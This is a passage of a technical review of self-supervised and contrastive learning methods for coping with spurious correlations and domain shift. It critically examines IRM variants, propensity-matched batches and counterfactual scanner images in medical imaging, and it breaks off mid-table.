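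Domain labels can also guide the choice of negatives. In *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control*, Lewis, Picard and colleagues (2026) describe a 2023 method that adjusts the temperature so that a negative counts more when it is likely to come from the same domain as the image. This works like the split by colour, where comparing red digits with other red digits made colour useless. On a variant of MNIST with an unseen test domain, they found that the method outperformed other approaches to domain generalisation. Their loss has no IRM-style invariance penalty, so selecting negatives can help on its own.

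### Why the data alone don't determine the environments

According to Matymov and colleagues, identifying spurious correlations requires suitable environments, which can't be defined without already knowing which correlations are spurious.

Even with labels, nothing in the pooled data favours one division into environments over another. If the two training environments of the coloured digits are pooled without their tags, colour agrees with the label in 85% of the images and shape in 75%. Suppose the pool is divided by whether colour agrees with the label. Colour then predicts the label perfectly in one group and is always wrong in the other, while shape is right 75% of the time in both, so IRM would keep shape. If the pool is divided by whether shape agrees with the label, shape becomes the unstable feature and IRM would keep colour, which is right 85% of the time in both groups.

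Without labels, the ambiguity is greater. Suppose one person wants to read the digits and another wants to sort the same pictures by colour. Their unlabelled data are identical, so any algorithm gives both people the same subsets and the same encoder. If the encoder discards whatever differs between the subsets, it must lose information that one of the two people needs.

IP-IRM avoids this dilemma by keeping every feature and trying to separate them, so in principle a split along the digits themselves does no harm. But whether predictions rely on colour or shape then depends on the classifier, which learns from labelled data. On Waterbirds, the background block would still help the classifier predict the training labels, however well the encoder has separated it. The NICO test is somewhat easier, because each animal appears in seven contexts during training, and even the rare contexts give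 the classifier some evidence that the background is unreliable.

The search also favours whichever feature the encoder represents most strongly, which helps if that feature is a nuisance, as background often is. *Mitigating Spurious Features in Contrastive Learning with Spectral Regularization* (2025) relies on a similar assumption without using environments. It attributes reliance on spurious features to the early dominance of a few directions in the representation, and adds a term that evens out the variance across directions. Neither method distinguishes a dominant nuisance from dominant content.

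Norman and Meir (2025), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning*, remove the class labels but keep the environments. They redefine invariance to mean that features have the same distribution in every environment. One of their methods, PICA, finds invariant linear directions, assuming the data are Gaussian. The other, VIAE, is a generative model with separate hidden variables for what the environments share and what varies between them. They report that the methods generalise across environments on synthetic data, modified versions of MNIST, and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.

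The features that count as invariant under this definition can differ from those under IRM's. In the photographs from Switzerland and Egypt, cows are much more common in one country than in the other, so matching the distributions would remove the animal's shape. In the standard coloured digits, about half of the images are red in both training environments, so colour by itself counts as invariant even though its link to the label varies. The definition works if the content is equally common in all environments and the style is not, but we can't confirm that from unlabelled data.

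Matymov and colleagues instead keep the labels and learn the environments. Their method, UAED, represents an environment as a transformation of the data, such as a rotation by some angle, and learns a probability distribution Π over these transformations along with the classifier. The loss combines the average error under Π, a robust penalty such as IRM's, and a term that keeps Π close to a distribution Π₀ chosen in advance. The last term is essential because training also minimises the loss over Π. Without it, Π could concentrate on one easy transformation, which would lower the average error and make the variance between environments zero.

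They prove a bound for test environments that follow a distribution G other than Π over the same transformations. For a loss between 0 and 1, moving from Π to G adds at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(G\,\|\,\Pi)/2}$ to the expected loss. The bound is weak for rare environments. If the test consists entirely of a transformation with probability 20% under Π, the added term is 0.90, and at 1% it is 1.5, more than the largest possible loss.

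Matymov and colleagues report that UAED improved worst-case accuracy on standard benchmarks, but someone still has to supply the transformations. Their examples of parameters to learn include the strength of a spurious correlation, and varying that strength requires knowing which feature is spurious.

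## Balanced training batches: the post-intervention distribution

When IP-IRM compares red digits only with other red digits, colour no longer helps tell them apart. *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning* (Qiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same effect more simply. It keeps the loss and augmentations of an existing method such as SimCLR and changes only which images share a training batch. If every animal in a batch stands on similar grass, the encoder can't use the grass to distinguish the photographs.

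### A batch as a small classification task

Qiang and colleagues treat each image as its own class, as ReLIC does, so a batch of N images becomes a classification task with N classes. One view in each pair is the label, $x^{\text{label}}$, and the other, $x^+$, is the example to classify. They describe masked autoencoders (MAE) the same way. An MAE hides patches of an image and learns to reconstruct them, and the complete image is the label.

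Each batch contains different images, so each is a different task. Qiang and colleagues suggest that this is why self-supervised encoders adapt well to new tasks. They also think it leaves the encoders open to spurious correlations, and describe the problem with a causal model:

$$x^+ = F(x^{\text{label}}, s) + \varepsilon$$

Here s is style, such as background or texture, and ε is noise. The function F is the same in every batch, but the link between style and label can change. In a batch with a cow on a pasture, a camel in the desert and a horse on a beach, the encoder can tell the photographs apart just as well by the ground as by the animal, so it can lower its loss by representing the ground.

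An appendix works through a case with two labels, +1 and −1, a content feature c and a style feature s. Both features are Gaussian. The mean of c has the same sign as the label, while the mean of s has that sign only with probability p. The best classifier's log-odds for the label +1 are then

$$2ac + \log\frac{p\,e^{bs} + (1-p)\,e^{-bs}}{p\,e^{-bs} + (1-p)\,e^{bs}}$$

where a and b reflect how informative the two features are. The style term disappears only when p = 0.5, which makes style independent of the label.

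Qiang and colleagues call a distribution with this independence a post-intervention distribution (PID):

$$p^{\text{PI}}(x^+, x^{\text{label}}, s) = p(x^+ \mid x^{\text{label}}, s)\; p(x^{\text{label}})\; p(s)$$

In ordinary batches, style follows $p(s \mid x^{\text{label}})$ instead of $p(s)$. The PID is the distribution we would get if we drew each picture's style at random, as in the example where a coin toss decides the ground in each photograph.

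### The minimax theorem

The main theorem states that a model trained to optimality on a PID is minimax optimal, meaning that its highest loss across all environments is as low as possible. The environments are all the distributions that share the same F but may link style to the label in any way. The result needs two assumptions:

- **Invertibility:** apart from noise, separate functions can recover the label and the style from $x^+$. Under a PID, label and style are then also independent given $x^+$.
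- **Diversity:** for every environment in which style and label are correlated, there is another environment where the best classifier from the first does worse than random guessing.

The coloured digits show what diversity means, since colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled training images but only 10% of the test images. These are the average losses of three predictors:

| Predictor | Training data | Test environment |
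|---|---|---|
| Best for the training data (shape and colour) | 0.35 | 1.38 |
| Best when colour is independent of the label (shape only) | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Random guessing | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The proof generalises the second and third rows. With N equally likely labels, guessing has a loss of log N. The loss of the PID classifier in any environment e is

$$L^e = \log N - \mathbb{E}_{p^e(x^{\text{label}},\, s)}\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(x^+ \mid x^{\text{label}}, s)\,\big\|\,p^{\text{PI}}(x^+ \mid s)\bigr) \;\le\; \log N$$

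because a KL divergence is never negative. The PID classifier is therefore at least as good as guessing everywhere. By the diversity assumption, any classifier that is optimal for an environment with a spurious correlation does worse than guessing somewhere, so its worst case is worse.

Wang, Saxon and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization*, had already proved nearly the same theorem for supervised learning. (They are a different team from those behind RICE and IP-IRM.) Wang, Saxon and colleagues list diversity among the theorem's conditions, while Qiang and colleagues, in the self-supervised version, use it in the proof but omit it from the formal statement. Qiang and colleagues also claim optimality over all models, but their proof only compares the PID classifier with classifiers that are optimal for some environment in the family.

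Qiang and colleagues then argue that minimising the worst-case loss also minimises the loss in every environment. The table contradicts this, since the predictor with the lower worst-case loss has the higher loss on the training data.

The theorem is also hard to apply to self-supervised learning, where the label is the identity of an image. Diversity would require environments in which a view's style points to the wrong photograph, but two crops of a cow on a pasture usually both show grass, so style points to the right one. The theorem also doesn't cover telling classes apart, such as cows and horses. ReLIC's argument about refinements at least addresses the step from single images to classes, whereas Qiang and colleagues rely on the idea that training on many tasks prepares the encoder for new ones.

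### Filling a batch by propensity score

The sampling method comes from medical statistics. Doctors may give a drug mostly to sicker patients, so directly comparing treated and untreated patients is misleading. Researchers can instead compare patients with the same propensity score, which is the probability of receiving the drug given their age, health and other characteristics. Here the image label corresponds to the treatment, and style to the patient's characteristics.

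1. Train a VAE on pairs of views. It learns to reconstruct $x^+$ from $x^{\text{label}}$ and a style vector s, and also learns the distribution $p(s \mid x^{\text{label}})$.
2. Use the VAE to draw a style vector for each pair of views.
3. Compute the pair's propensity score, a list with one probability for every image in the dataset:
$$p(x_j^{\text{label}} \mid s) = \frac{p(s \mid x_j^{\text{label}})}{\sum_i p(s \mid x_i^{\text{label}})}$$
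4. Pick one pair at random and add the *a* other pairs with the most similar scores, measured by a distance between probability distributions.
5. Train the encoder on this batch with its usual loss, then build the next batch.

For example, take four photographs: a cow on grass, a horse on grass, a cow on sand and a horse on sand. Suppose the VAE has learned a style variable with two values, grass and sand, and assigns a probability of 0.9 to the actual ground in each photograph. The score has one entry per photograph, in the order above. It is (0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05) for both photographs on grass and (0.05, 0.05, 0.45, 0.45) for both on sand. The distance is zero within each pair and 0.37 between pairs, so with *a* = 1 the cow on grass always shares a batch with the horse on grass.

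Now compare an encoder that represents only the ground with one that represents only the animal. Let two views have a similarity of 2 if they match in the feature the encoder represents and −2 if they don't. For a temperature of 1 and one view of the other photograph, the contrastive losses for the cow on grass are:

| Other photograph in the batch | Encoder that represents the ground | Encoder that represents the animal |
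|---|---|---|
| Horse on grass (matched batch) | 0.693 | 0.018 |
| Cow on sand | 0.018 | 0.693 |
| Horse on sand | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Average over random batches | 0.243 | 0.243 |

The two encoders do equally well with random batches. With matched batches, the encoder that represents the ground performs at chance, while the one that represents the animal is almost always right.

If the VAE had stored the animal as style, the method would instead put the two cows together, and training would favour the ground. Batch size also matters. With *a* = 3, all four photographs would share one batch, so matching would change nothing. A real batch of 256 needs 256 photographs with nearly the same style.

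### Whether the VAE finds the style

It is not obvious why the VAE would store the background in s. The view that serves as the label usually shows the grass already, so to reconstruct the other view, s mainly has to encode how the crop and colours differ. Those differences come from the augmentation, so matching batches on them would not give cows and horses the same backgrounds.

Qiang and colleagues prove that the model's parameters can be identified up to a linear transformation, assuming that style s follows a particular family of distributions given the label and that there are enough combinations of labels and environments. If s has n dimensions and the family uses k statistics for each, the theorem needs nk + 1 suitably varied combinations. That number is easy to reach when every image is its own label. But they acknowledge that they have no proof that the VAE directly identifies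 the spurious variable, and that this depends on the assumed family, which they call a strong assumption.

Their description of the VAE is also incomplete. A small network sets the parameters of $p(s \mid x^{\text{label}})$, and its stated input is the average of all the images in the batch, or in the whole dataset when computing the propensity scores. If that is its only input, $p(s \mid x_j^{\text{label}})$ is the same for every image, so all the propensity scores are identical and can't be used for matching. Presumably the network also receives the individual image, as the formula requires.

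Another theorem states that a batch with perfectly matching scores follows a post-intervention distribution (PID). The printed proof doesn't establish this, because it concludes that the label's distribution given style is the same in the balanced batches as in the original data, where style and label were correlated. It also wrongly expands PID as "Permuted and Injected Distribution". The theorem's claim still holds for a single batch if the propensity scores are correct, because among images with the same score, style carries no further information about the label.

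Wang and colleagues give a more careful result for their supervised version, which matches each example with *a* examples from other classes. If there are m classes and the matches are perfect, the label's distribution given style z becomes

$$\hat p(y \mid z) = \frac{1}{a+1}\left(\frac{a}{m-1} + \frac{m-a-1}{m-1}\; p(y \mid z)\right)$$

Suppose there are ten digits, and 80% of the examples in a certain colour show the same digit. One match per example lowers this to 41%, five to 15%, and nine to 10%, which is exact balance. Perfect matches are unlikely in practice, and increasing the number of matches per example, *a*, brings in worse ones. In the paper's experiments on coloured digits, accuracy rose with *a* at first, then levelled off and declined slightly.

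Matching also requires a lot of computation. Qiang and colleagues estimate that the computation per batch grows with the square of the dataset's size. Comparing each of ImageNet's 1.3 million images with every other would take about 1.7 trillion comparisons, so a practical implementation would have to reuse scores or search only part of the data.

### Results on new styles and reversed correlations

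Matched batches improved every result in the out-of-distribution tests:

| Test | Base method | Random batches | Matched batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, paintings (not in training) | SimCLR | 74.3% | 79.2% |
| PACS, paintings (not in training) | BYOL | 64.5% | 70.8% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | SimCLR | 19.2% | 24.9% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | MAE | 17.6% | 22.1% |
| Coloured digits, colours reversed | SimCLR | 12.7% | 23.5% |
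| Coloured digits, colours reversed | MAE | 15.1% | 24.9% |

The most encouraging evidence comes from PACS. The models trained on photographs, sketches and cartoons, but not paintings. SimCLR gained between 1.6 and 2.9 points on the three training styles and 4.9 on paintings. BYOL gained at most 2.3 points on the training styles and 6.3 on paintings. We would expect larger gains on the unseen style if the encoder depends less on style. However, this test holds out only paintings, not each of the four styles in turn.

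On OfficeHome, which shows everyday objects in four styles, the researchers trained on one style and tested on another. SimCLR improved in all twelve combinations, by 1.4 to 6.8 points and by 2.9 on average.

The results on Waterbirds and the coloured digits are still very poor. On the worst Waterbirds group, the encoder reaches 24.9% accuracy, while random guessing would reach 50%, so the classifier still follows the background most of the time. The average accuracy of 78.0% on the same test hides this problem.

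The 23.5% score on the coloured digits is harder to interpret because the task description mentions ten digit classes but specifies training colours only for "0" and "1". With ten classes, 23.5% would be a modest improvement over the 10% expected from guessing, but with two classes guessing would score 50%, and 23.5% would mean that the model still relies mainly on colour. Either way, the score is far below what shape alone should allow, since only 10% of the labels are random.

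Balanced batches can work much better when labels are available. On a ten-class version of the coloured digits, Wang and colleagues used them to raise ERM's accuracy from 14.3% to 69.8%, close to the ceiling of 75%. When they varied the strength of the colour correlation at test time, accuracy fell steadily with ordinary batches but hardly changed with balanced ones. This is direct evidence that the classifier trained on balanced batches had stopped relying on colour.

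Balancing worked less well on the two-class version of the digits, where it raised ERM's accuracy from 10.0% to 37.6%, still worse than guessing. The identifiability condition may explain this, because two classes in two environments give only four combinations, enough to identify three style parameters, while ten classes give enough for 19. Across the seven DomainBed datasets, balancing raised ERM's average accuracy from 66.6% to 68.2%, but most of that gain came from the two-class digits. On the other six datasets, the average gain was about half a point, and accuracy on VLCS fell.

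### What could cause the gains

The experiments by Qiang and colleagues are better designed than the comparison between ReLIC and SimCLR. They keep each base method's loss, augmentations and hyperparameters and change only the sampling, so any difference should come from the sampling procedure as a whole. The results are averages over five runs, but the OOD tables don't include the spread between runs.

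They also initialised an encoder from the VAE and then trained it with SimCLR. It reached 68.7%, slightly below the 70.2% of ordinary SimCLR, while matched batches reached 73.3%. The gain from matched batches therefore doesn't come from reusing what the VAE has learned about images.

As with IP-IRM, it could still come from harder negatives, because images with similar propensity scores probably look alike in many ways. A useful control would fill batches with images that are similar by some other measure.

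The gains for BYOL and MAE are harder to explain, because neither method compares an image with the other images in its batch. Putting a horse on grass next to a cow on grass therefore can't make the grass useless for these losses. BYOL normalises some of its internal values over the batch, so the other images can affect it indirectly, but masked autoencoders normally lack that step. Matching may also change how often each image appears in training, since it picks images with many close neighbours more often. The mechanism in the theorem probably doesn't explain MAE's 4.5-point improvement on the worst Waterbirds group.

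The background of every Waterbirds picture is known, so a simple test of this mechanism would be to fill SimCLR's batches using the true backgrounds instead of the VAE's estimates. Wang and colleagues did this for colour in the supervised case and found that accuracy rose with the share of balanced examples. If accuracy on the worst group stayed near 25% even with correct matching, the batches would be too weak a remedy, whereas a large improvement would mean that the VAE's estimates were the problem.

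### Problems in the reported numbers

In their main text, Qiang and colleagues count semi-supervised, transfer and few-shot learning as OOD tasks. For the semi-supervised test, they fine-tune the encoder on 1% or 10% of ImageNet's labels and evaluate it on ImageNet, so the training and test photographs come from the same distribution. The transfer and few-shot tests use new tasks or classes, but they don't change a style that was correlated with the label in training. The tests that do change such a style appear only in an appendix. On their conference poster, the researchers list the OOD datasets separately from these tasks.

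Several numbers are also inconsistent. The PACS averages do not match the results they summarise:

| Method | Printed average | Mean of the four styles |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 80.7% | 83.25% |
| SimCLR with matched batches | 85.0% | 86.2% |
| BYOL | 74.2% | 78.9% |
| BYOL with matched batches | 78.9% | 81.7% |

The printed averages overstate the gain from matched batches. When the averages are recalculated, the gain falls from 4.3 to 2.9 points for SimCLR and from 4.7 to 2.8 for BYOL. The printed average for BYOL with matched batches is the same as the recalculated average for BYOL without them, so a copying error may explain part of the discrepancy. The results for individual styles, including paintings, don't depend on these averages.

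In the semi-supervised table, two rows for encoders trained for 200 passes look swapped. With 1% of the labels, BYOL appears to fall from 54.8% to 46.5% with matched batches, while MoCo appears to jump from 43.8% to 57.4%. Exchanging the two matched-batch results would give gains of 2.6 and 2.7 points, in line with the rest of the table. The text also reports improvements of more than 3% after 1,000 passes, but the table's largest gain at that length is 2.8 points.

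The comparison on ordinary ImageNet photographs lists ReLICv2 at 72.2% after 1,000 passes, but the ReLICv2 paper reports 77.1%. The best result with matched batches is 77.8%, so using the paper's figure reduces the lead over ReLICv2 from 5.6 points to 0.7. This weakens the claim that the method clearly outperforms the best existing ones, but it doesn't affect the comparisons between matched and random batches.

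The proceedings entry for the paper by Qiang and colleagues lists no correction, and there doesn't seem to be an independent replication yet. They have published code for the sampling method, which could show what the VAE's small network receives as input and how they computed the PACS averages.

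## Generated counterfactual images: changing the scanner in medical scans

In *Counterfactual contrastive learning* (2024), Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues use a generative model to create the second view, whereas Qiang and colleagues use one only to choose which images share a batch. The generator takes a medical scan and produces the image that another scanner would have taken of the same patient. Contrastive training then treats the real and generated images as a matching pair, so the scanner no longer helps the model match them. In *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning* (2024), Roschewitz and colleagues add a second training objective to this method and test how good the generator has to be.

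### Why standard augmentations imitate a scanner poorly

An X-ray's appearance depends on the scanner's hardware, its calibration and the software that processes the image. Changing the brightness and contrast of the finished image reproduces little of this variation. In PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays from two scanners, some images from one scanner also have text printed on them, which recolouring cannot remove.

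Two crops of one image therefore still contain traces of the scanner, and the contrastive loss rewards an encoder for using those traces to match the crops. The reward is greatest for rare scanners. In EMBED, an American collection of mammograms, one scanner model took about 90% of the images. Recognising that model rules out only about 10% of the other images, whereas recognising a scanner that took 5% of the images rules out about 95%. Differences between scanners are also often much larger than differences between diagnoses, so an encoder can easily represent the scanner more strongly than the disease.

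### The three steps of a counterfactual

The generator follows a structural causal model, in which the image x is a function of its known causes and of noise:

$$x := f(\mathrm{pa}, u)$$

The known causes, or parents, are written pa. For mammograms the only parent is the scanner, and for chest X-rays the parents are the scanner and the patient's sex. The noise u covers everything else, including anatomy, posture and disease.

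The function f is a hierarchical variational autoencoder (HVAE), a VAE with several layers of hidden variables z. Given z and the parents, its decoder predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every pixel. A counterfactual then takes three steps:

1. Infer the noise. The HVAE's encoder infers z from the real image and its parents. Whatever the decoder fails to reproduce becomes a second noise term, $\varepsilon = (x - \mu(z, \mathrm{pa}))/\sigma(z, \mathrm{pa})$.
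2. Change the scanner. Replace pa with new values $\widetilde{\mathrm{pa}}$, which is the intervention do(scanner = B).
3. Regenerate the image with the same noise: $\tilde x = \mu(z, \widetilde{\mathrm{pa}}) + \sigma(z, \widetilde{\mathrm{pa}})\,\varepsilon$.

Roschewitz and colleagues fix σ at one value, so the last equation simplifies to

$$\tilde x = x + \mu(z, \widetilde{\mathrm{pa}}) - \mu(z, \mathrm{pa})$$

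Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.62, and the decoder predicts 0.60 for the actual scanner and 0.45 for the other one. The 0.02 that the decoder missed is added to the second prediction, so the new brightness is 0.47. This preserves anatomical detail too fine for the decoder to model, but also any scanner noise that fine, which an encoder could still use to match the views.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues re-rendered their artificial scenes. This is impossible with a patient, but the HVAE learns to approximate it. Training the HVAE requires an environment tag for each image (the scanner that took it) but no diagnoses.

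### Pairing real and generated images

In CF-SimCLR, Roschewitz and colleagues' version of SimCLR, the program picks a target scanner for each real image at random from all those in the training set. The first view starts from the real image, and the second starts from the generated image unless the program picked the original scanner, in which case it also starts from the real one. Both views then get the usual random crops and colour changes, and SimCLR's loss is unchanged. EMBED's training set has five scanners, so 80% of pairs combine two different scanners. PadChest has two, so half of its pairs do.

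They also applied the idea to DINO-v2, which, like BYOL, uses a slowly updated copy of the network instead of explicit negatives. DINO-v2 takes two large crops and eight small ones from each image. In CF-DINO, one large crop and four small ones come from the real image, and the rest come from its counterfactual.

Both versions train on many more images than their base methods, and the added images balance the data across scanners. Either change could help by itself. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore trained controls, called SimCLR+ and DINO+, on the same real and generated images but treated each image as a separate example, so both views of an example come from the same scanner, as in ordinary training. Comparing CF-SimCLR with SimCLR+ isolates the effect of the pairing.

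### Results on X-rays and mammograms

The chest X-ray task is to detect pneumonia. Roschewitz and colleagues pretrained on about 65,000 images from PadChest and tested on PadChest and two external collections, CheXpert and RSNA Pneumonia. The mammography task is to classify breast density into four categories, which matters for estimating cancer risk. For this task, they pretrained on 223,000 images from EMBED. They held out one of its six scanners, the Senographe Essential, and also tested on VinDr-Mammo, a Vietnamese collection from two other scanners.

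They measured performance by ROC-AUC. For pneumonia, this is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random image with the disease than to one without it, so guessing scores 50%. The table shows gains in percentage points over the base method with linear evaluation, averaged over three runs:

| Test images | Labelled images for the classifier | Base method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
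| PadChest, "Imaging" scanner | 3,249 | SimCLR | 2.5 |
| PadChest, "Phillips" scanner | 3,249 | SimCLR | 0.6 |
| EMBED, Clearview CSm (rare) | about 2,200 | SimCLR | 3 |
| EMBED, Senographe Pristina (rare) | about 2,200 | SimCLR | 1.3 |
| EMBED, Lorad Selenia (rare) | about 2,200 | SimCLR | 0.7 |
| EMBED, Senograph 2000D (rare) | about 2,200 | DINO-v2 | 4 |
| VinDr-Mammo (external) | 560–1,121 | SimCLR | 4–6 |
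| VinDr-Mammo, PlanMed Nuance (external) | 1,121 | DINO-v2 | 6 |
| RSNA Pneumonia (external) | 2,158 | DINO-v2 | 3.5 |

The gains are largest for scanners that were rare or absent in pretraining, as the argument about shortcuts would predict. They shrink as the number of labels grows. On the PlanMed Nuance scanner, CF-DINO's lead falls from 6 points with 1,121 labelled images to 2 with 2,803 and to nothing with 11,212. With enough labels, a classifier can learn a separate rule for each scanner, so it matters less whether the encoder has aligned images from different scanners. CF-DINO did slightly worse than DINO-v2 in two of the linear evaluations on CheXpert, which has unreliable labels that software extracted from written reports.

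CF-SimCLR also consistently beat SimCLR+, which improved on SimCLR for only some scanners. Much of the gain therefore comes from the pairing. The exception is VinDr-Mammo, where CF-DINO and DINO+ performed about equally. The 6-point gain there, the largest for DINO-v2 in the table, apparently comes from the additional images rather than the pairing.

These tests are easier than recognising the cow on the beach, because Roschewitz and colleagues trained a new classifier for every external collection with labels from that collection. The results show that the encoder transfers well to unfamiliar scanners when some labelled images from them are available, but not that a finished classifier would keep working when a hospital replaces its scanner. The same limit applies to the Senographe Essential, for which the results appear only in graphs. The tests on rare scanners in EMBED are closer to a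 real shift, because the classifier learns mostly from the common scanner. If 2,200 labelled images follow the proportions of the collection, a scanner with a 5% share contributes about 110 of them.

To test invariance more directly, Roschewitz and colleagues reduced each mammogram's representation to 16 numbers and trained a classifier to identify the scanner from them. Its accuracy, averaged over scanners, was 85% for SimCLR, 87% for SimCLR+ and 68% for CF-SimCLR. Balancing the training set with generated images (SimCLR+) thus removed no scanner information, while pairing (CF-SimCLR) removed some. Guessing would give an accuracy of 20% or less, so the CF-SimCLR encoder is still only partly invariant.

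### Whether the generator changes only the scanner

If the generator erases a faint shadow on the lung along with the marks of the scanner, the encoder learns to ignore such shadows.

Roschewitz and colleagues check their generator with three measures. Effectiveness is the share of generated images that a scanner classifier, trained on real images, assigns to the intended scanner. It was 94% for the chest X-rays and 77% for the mammograms. Composition is the error after "changing" the scanner to the one that actually took the image, and reversibility is the error after changing the scanner and changing it back. They compared three generators for EMBED:

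| Generator | Effectiveness | Reversibility error | Composition error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HVAE after one pass through the data | 49% | 0.001 | 8 × 10⁻¹² |
| HVAE after 20 passes (main experiments) | 77% | 0.002 | 5 × 10⁻¹² |
| The same, fine-tuned with classifiers | 96% | 0.004 | 5 × 10⁻¹² |

The composition errors are practically zero, but this is weak evidence of quality because, when the scanner stays the same, the two predictions in the simplified equation cancel and leave x, however poor the HVAE is. Reversibility is also weak evidence, because a generator that never changed anything would have a perfect score, and the least trained generator has the best score here. None of the three measures tests whether signs of pneumonia or dense tissue survive a change of scanner, though the better diagnostic results suggest that they mostly do.

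Even the generator with 49% effectiveness produced encoders at least as good as those from ordinary SimCLR. This makes sense because a generator that changes too little leaves the encoder with ordinary augmentation, while one that changes too much teaches it a false invariance. Fine-tuning the generator raised ROC-AUC on the very rare Senographe Pristina by 0.5 to 4 points, depending on the number of labels, but made little difference on the Clearview CSm. Roschewitz and colleagues conclude that effectiveness above 80% is satisfactory. Their main mammography generator falls just short of that level.

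High effectiveness can also mean that the generator has changed signs of disease along with the scanner's appearance. Suppose 30% of the patients on scanner A have pneumonia and only 10% of those on scanner B, perhaps because the two serve different wards. To make the converted images from A match the real images from B as a group, a generator would have to remove the signs of pneumonia from two-thirds of the patients who have it. A scanner classifier can't detect this error, because removing pneumonia makes an image look more like one from B. The causal graph rules this problem out by assumption, since it has no common cause of scanner and disease. Fine-tuning encourages the error because it trains the HVAE to produce images that classifiers label as intended. Roschewitz and colleagues cite a finding by Xia and colleagues (2024) that this step can exaggerate attributes it should leave unchanged.

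Later measurements show that unintended changes do happen. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) changed the direction from which the X-rays pass through the chest, then used classifiers to check the patient's other attributes. The classifier recognised the patient's original sex in only 73% of images from an HVAE, compared with 95% from a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. The classifier's own mistakes therefore can't explain most of the loss with the HVAE. Roschewitz and colleagues had preferred an HVAE partly because diffusion models don't always preserve identity. Xing and colleagues used a different dataset and made a larger geometric change, so the HVAE may preserve more when only the scanner changes.

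Generating the images takes a modest amount of computation. One graphics card produced over a million mammograms in less than seven hours, and training the HVAE took 20 passes through the data, compared with 450 for SimCLR.

### Other variables, other notions of style

The same method works with any recorded variable that the generator can change. Roschewitz and colleagues paired chest X-rays with generated images of the same patient as the other sex, because SimCLR's encoder was worse at detecting pneumonia in women. With the fewest labels, ROC-AUC for women rose by 2 points on PadChest and 5 on CheXpert. The gap between the sexes also narrowed on RSNA Pneumonia, but partly because performance for men fell slightly.

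Somebody has to decide that sex is irrelevant to the task. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend analysing the data for likely biases and then asking medical experts which variables a model should ignore.

Even a disease can count as style if the task is not to diagnose it. Lafargue-Hauret, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel-level Counterfactual Contrastive Learning for Medical Image Segmentation*, want to outline the lungs in X-rays of patients with pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs that hides part of them. Their HVAE generates versions of an X-ray in which the scanner, the effusion or both are changed, and the loss matches pixels at the same location in the real and generated images. The same training would be harmful for diagnosing effusion, because the effusion would then be content.

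The researchers fine-tuned the networks on 70 hand-annotated images and measured how well the predicted and hand-drawn outlines overlap, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. Their best method without labels in pretraining scored 92.8, against 92.3 for VADeR, the pixel-level method it extends, and 90.9 for SimCLR. For patients with effusion, the scores were 91.1, 90.3 and 88.6. The half-point lead over VADeR is small compared with the standard deviation of 2.2 points across the five test splits. All the images came from PadChest, so the experiment doesn't test performance on images from a new hospital.

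Xing and colleagues provide stronger evidence that generated images can remove a shortcut, though for a supervised classifier. They built training sets in which the direction of the X-rays correlated with effusion. When the correlation was strongest, changing the direction altered the classifier's diagnosis in 59% of images. Adding generated images with the direction reversed to the training set cut this rate to 11.5%, close to the level without bias. Cropping, rotation, colour changes and erasing parts of the image did not keep the rate that low. However, the test also used generated images, so the classifier may partly have learned to ignore the generator's particular way of changing the direction.

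Ordinary photographs have no label like "scanner" to specify what the generator should change. In *GenView++*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a pretrained diffusion model to make a new image from a noisy summary of the original. Too little noise gives a near copy, and too much may turn a cow into another animal, which they call semantic drift. They set the amount of noise according to how much of the picture the main object fills, and give more weight to pairs with similar foregrounds and different backgrounds. This improved MoCo-v2 by 2.5 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which is weak evidence of how it would perform in new environments. The diffusion model also learned from outside data, so some of the gain may come from those data. *CDG-MAE* (2025) avoids that problem by mainly using a diffusion model trained on ImageNet without labels. Its generated views vary in pose and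 perspective, changes that cropping and recolouring can't produce.

Researchers can check the generator better with brain scans, because some volunteers have been scanned on different machines at several hospitals. This lets researchers compare a generated image with a real one of the same person. *Contrastive anatomy contrast disentanglement*, which uses a contrastive loss to help train the generator itself, reports that its images matched such scans 7% better than earlier methods did on a pixel-level measure. It also reports an 18% improvement in predicting age from brain scans taken on scanners not used in training.

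## Independent tests and large-scale training with few augmentations

The teams that proposed ReLIC, IP-IRM, matched batches and generated counterfactuals also ran the experiments that showed their benefits. Other researchers have mostly tested the simpler methods these build on, such as SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL. Their results show how well matching augmented views protects a classifier from spurious correlations, and whether the choice of augmentations still matters when training data are plentiful. They can't confirm that adding an invariance penalty helps.

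### Retraining the classifier in the new environment

In *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) compared eight ways to train an encoder, all with the same standard augmentations. Three methods (SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL) match augmented views of an image, four are autoencoders, including the VAE, and one is supervised learning. Shi and colleagues expected the encoders trained without labels to cope better with new environments. A supervised network doesn't need to learn shape if colour already predicts the label, whereas both shape and colour help an encoder reconstruct an image or tell it apart from others.

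To separate the encoder's failures from the classifier's, they trained two linear classifiers on each frozen encoder. One learned from labelled images of the original environment and the other from a small labelled sample of the new one. They used four datasets:

- MNIST-CIFAR joins a handwritten digit to a small photograph. In training, a 0 always comes with a car and a 1 with a plane. In the new environment the pairing is random, and the classifier has to recognise the photograph.
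- CdSprites shows three shapes, each with its own colour in training and a random colour in the new environment. The classifier has to recognise the shape.
- Camelyon17 consists of tissue scans from several hospitals, and the task is to detect breast cancer.
- FMoW consists of satellite images from five continents, and the task is to name the type of infrastructure. The score is worst-group accuracy.

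They also made versions of Camelyon17 and FMoW with a controllable shift by leaving out training images. For example, they could keep only healthy tissue from one hospital and only tumours from another, so that the hospital predicted the label perfectly.

Each cell of the table gives average accuracy in the new environment, first for the original classifier and then for the retrained one. The second figure is as reported, and the first is that figure minus the reported gain from retraining.

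| Test | View-matching methods | Autoencoders | Supervised |
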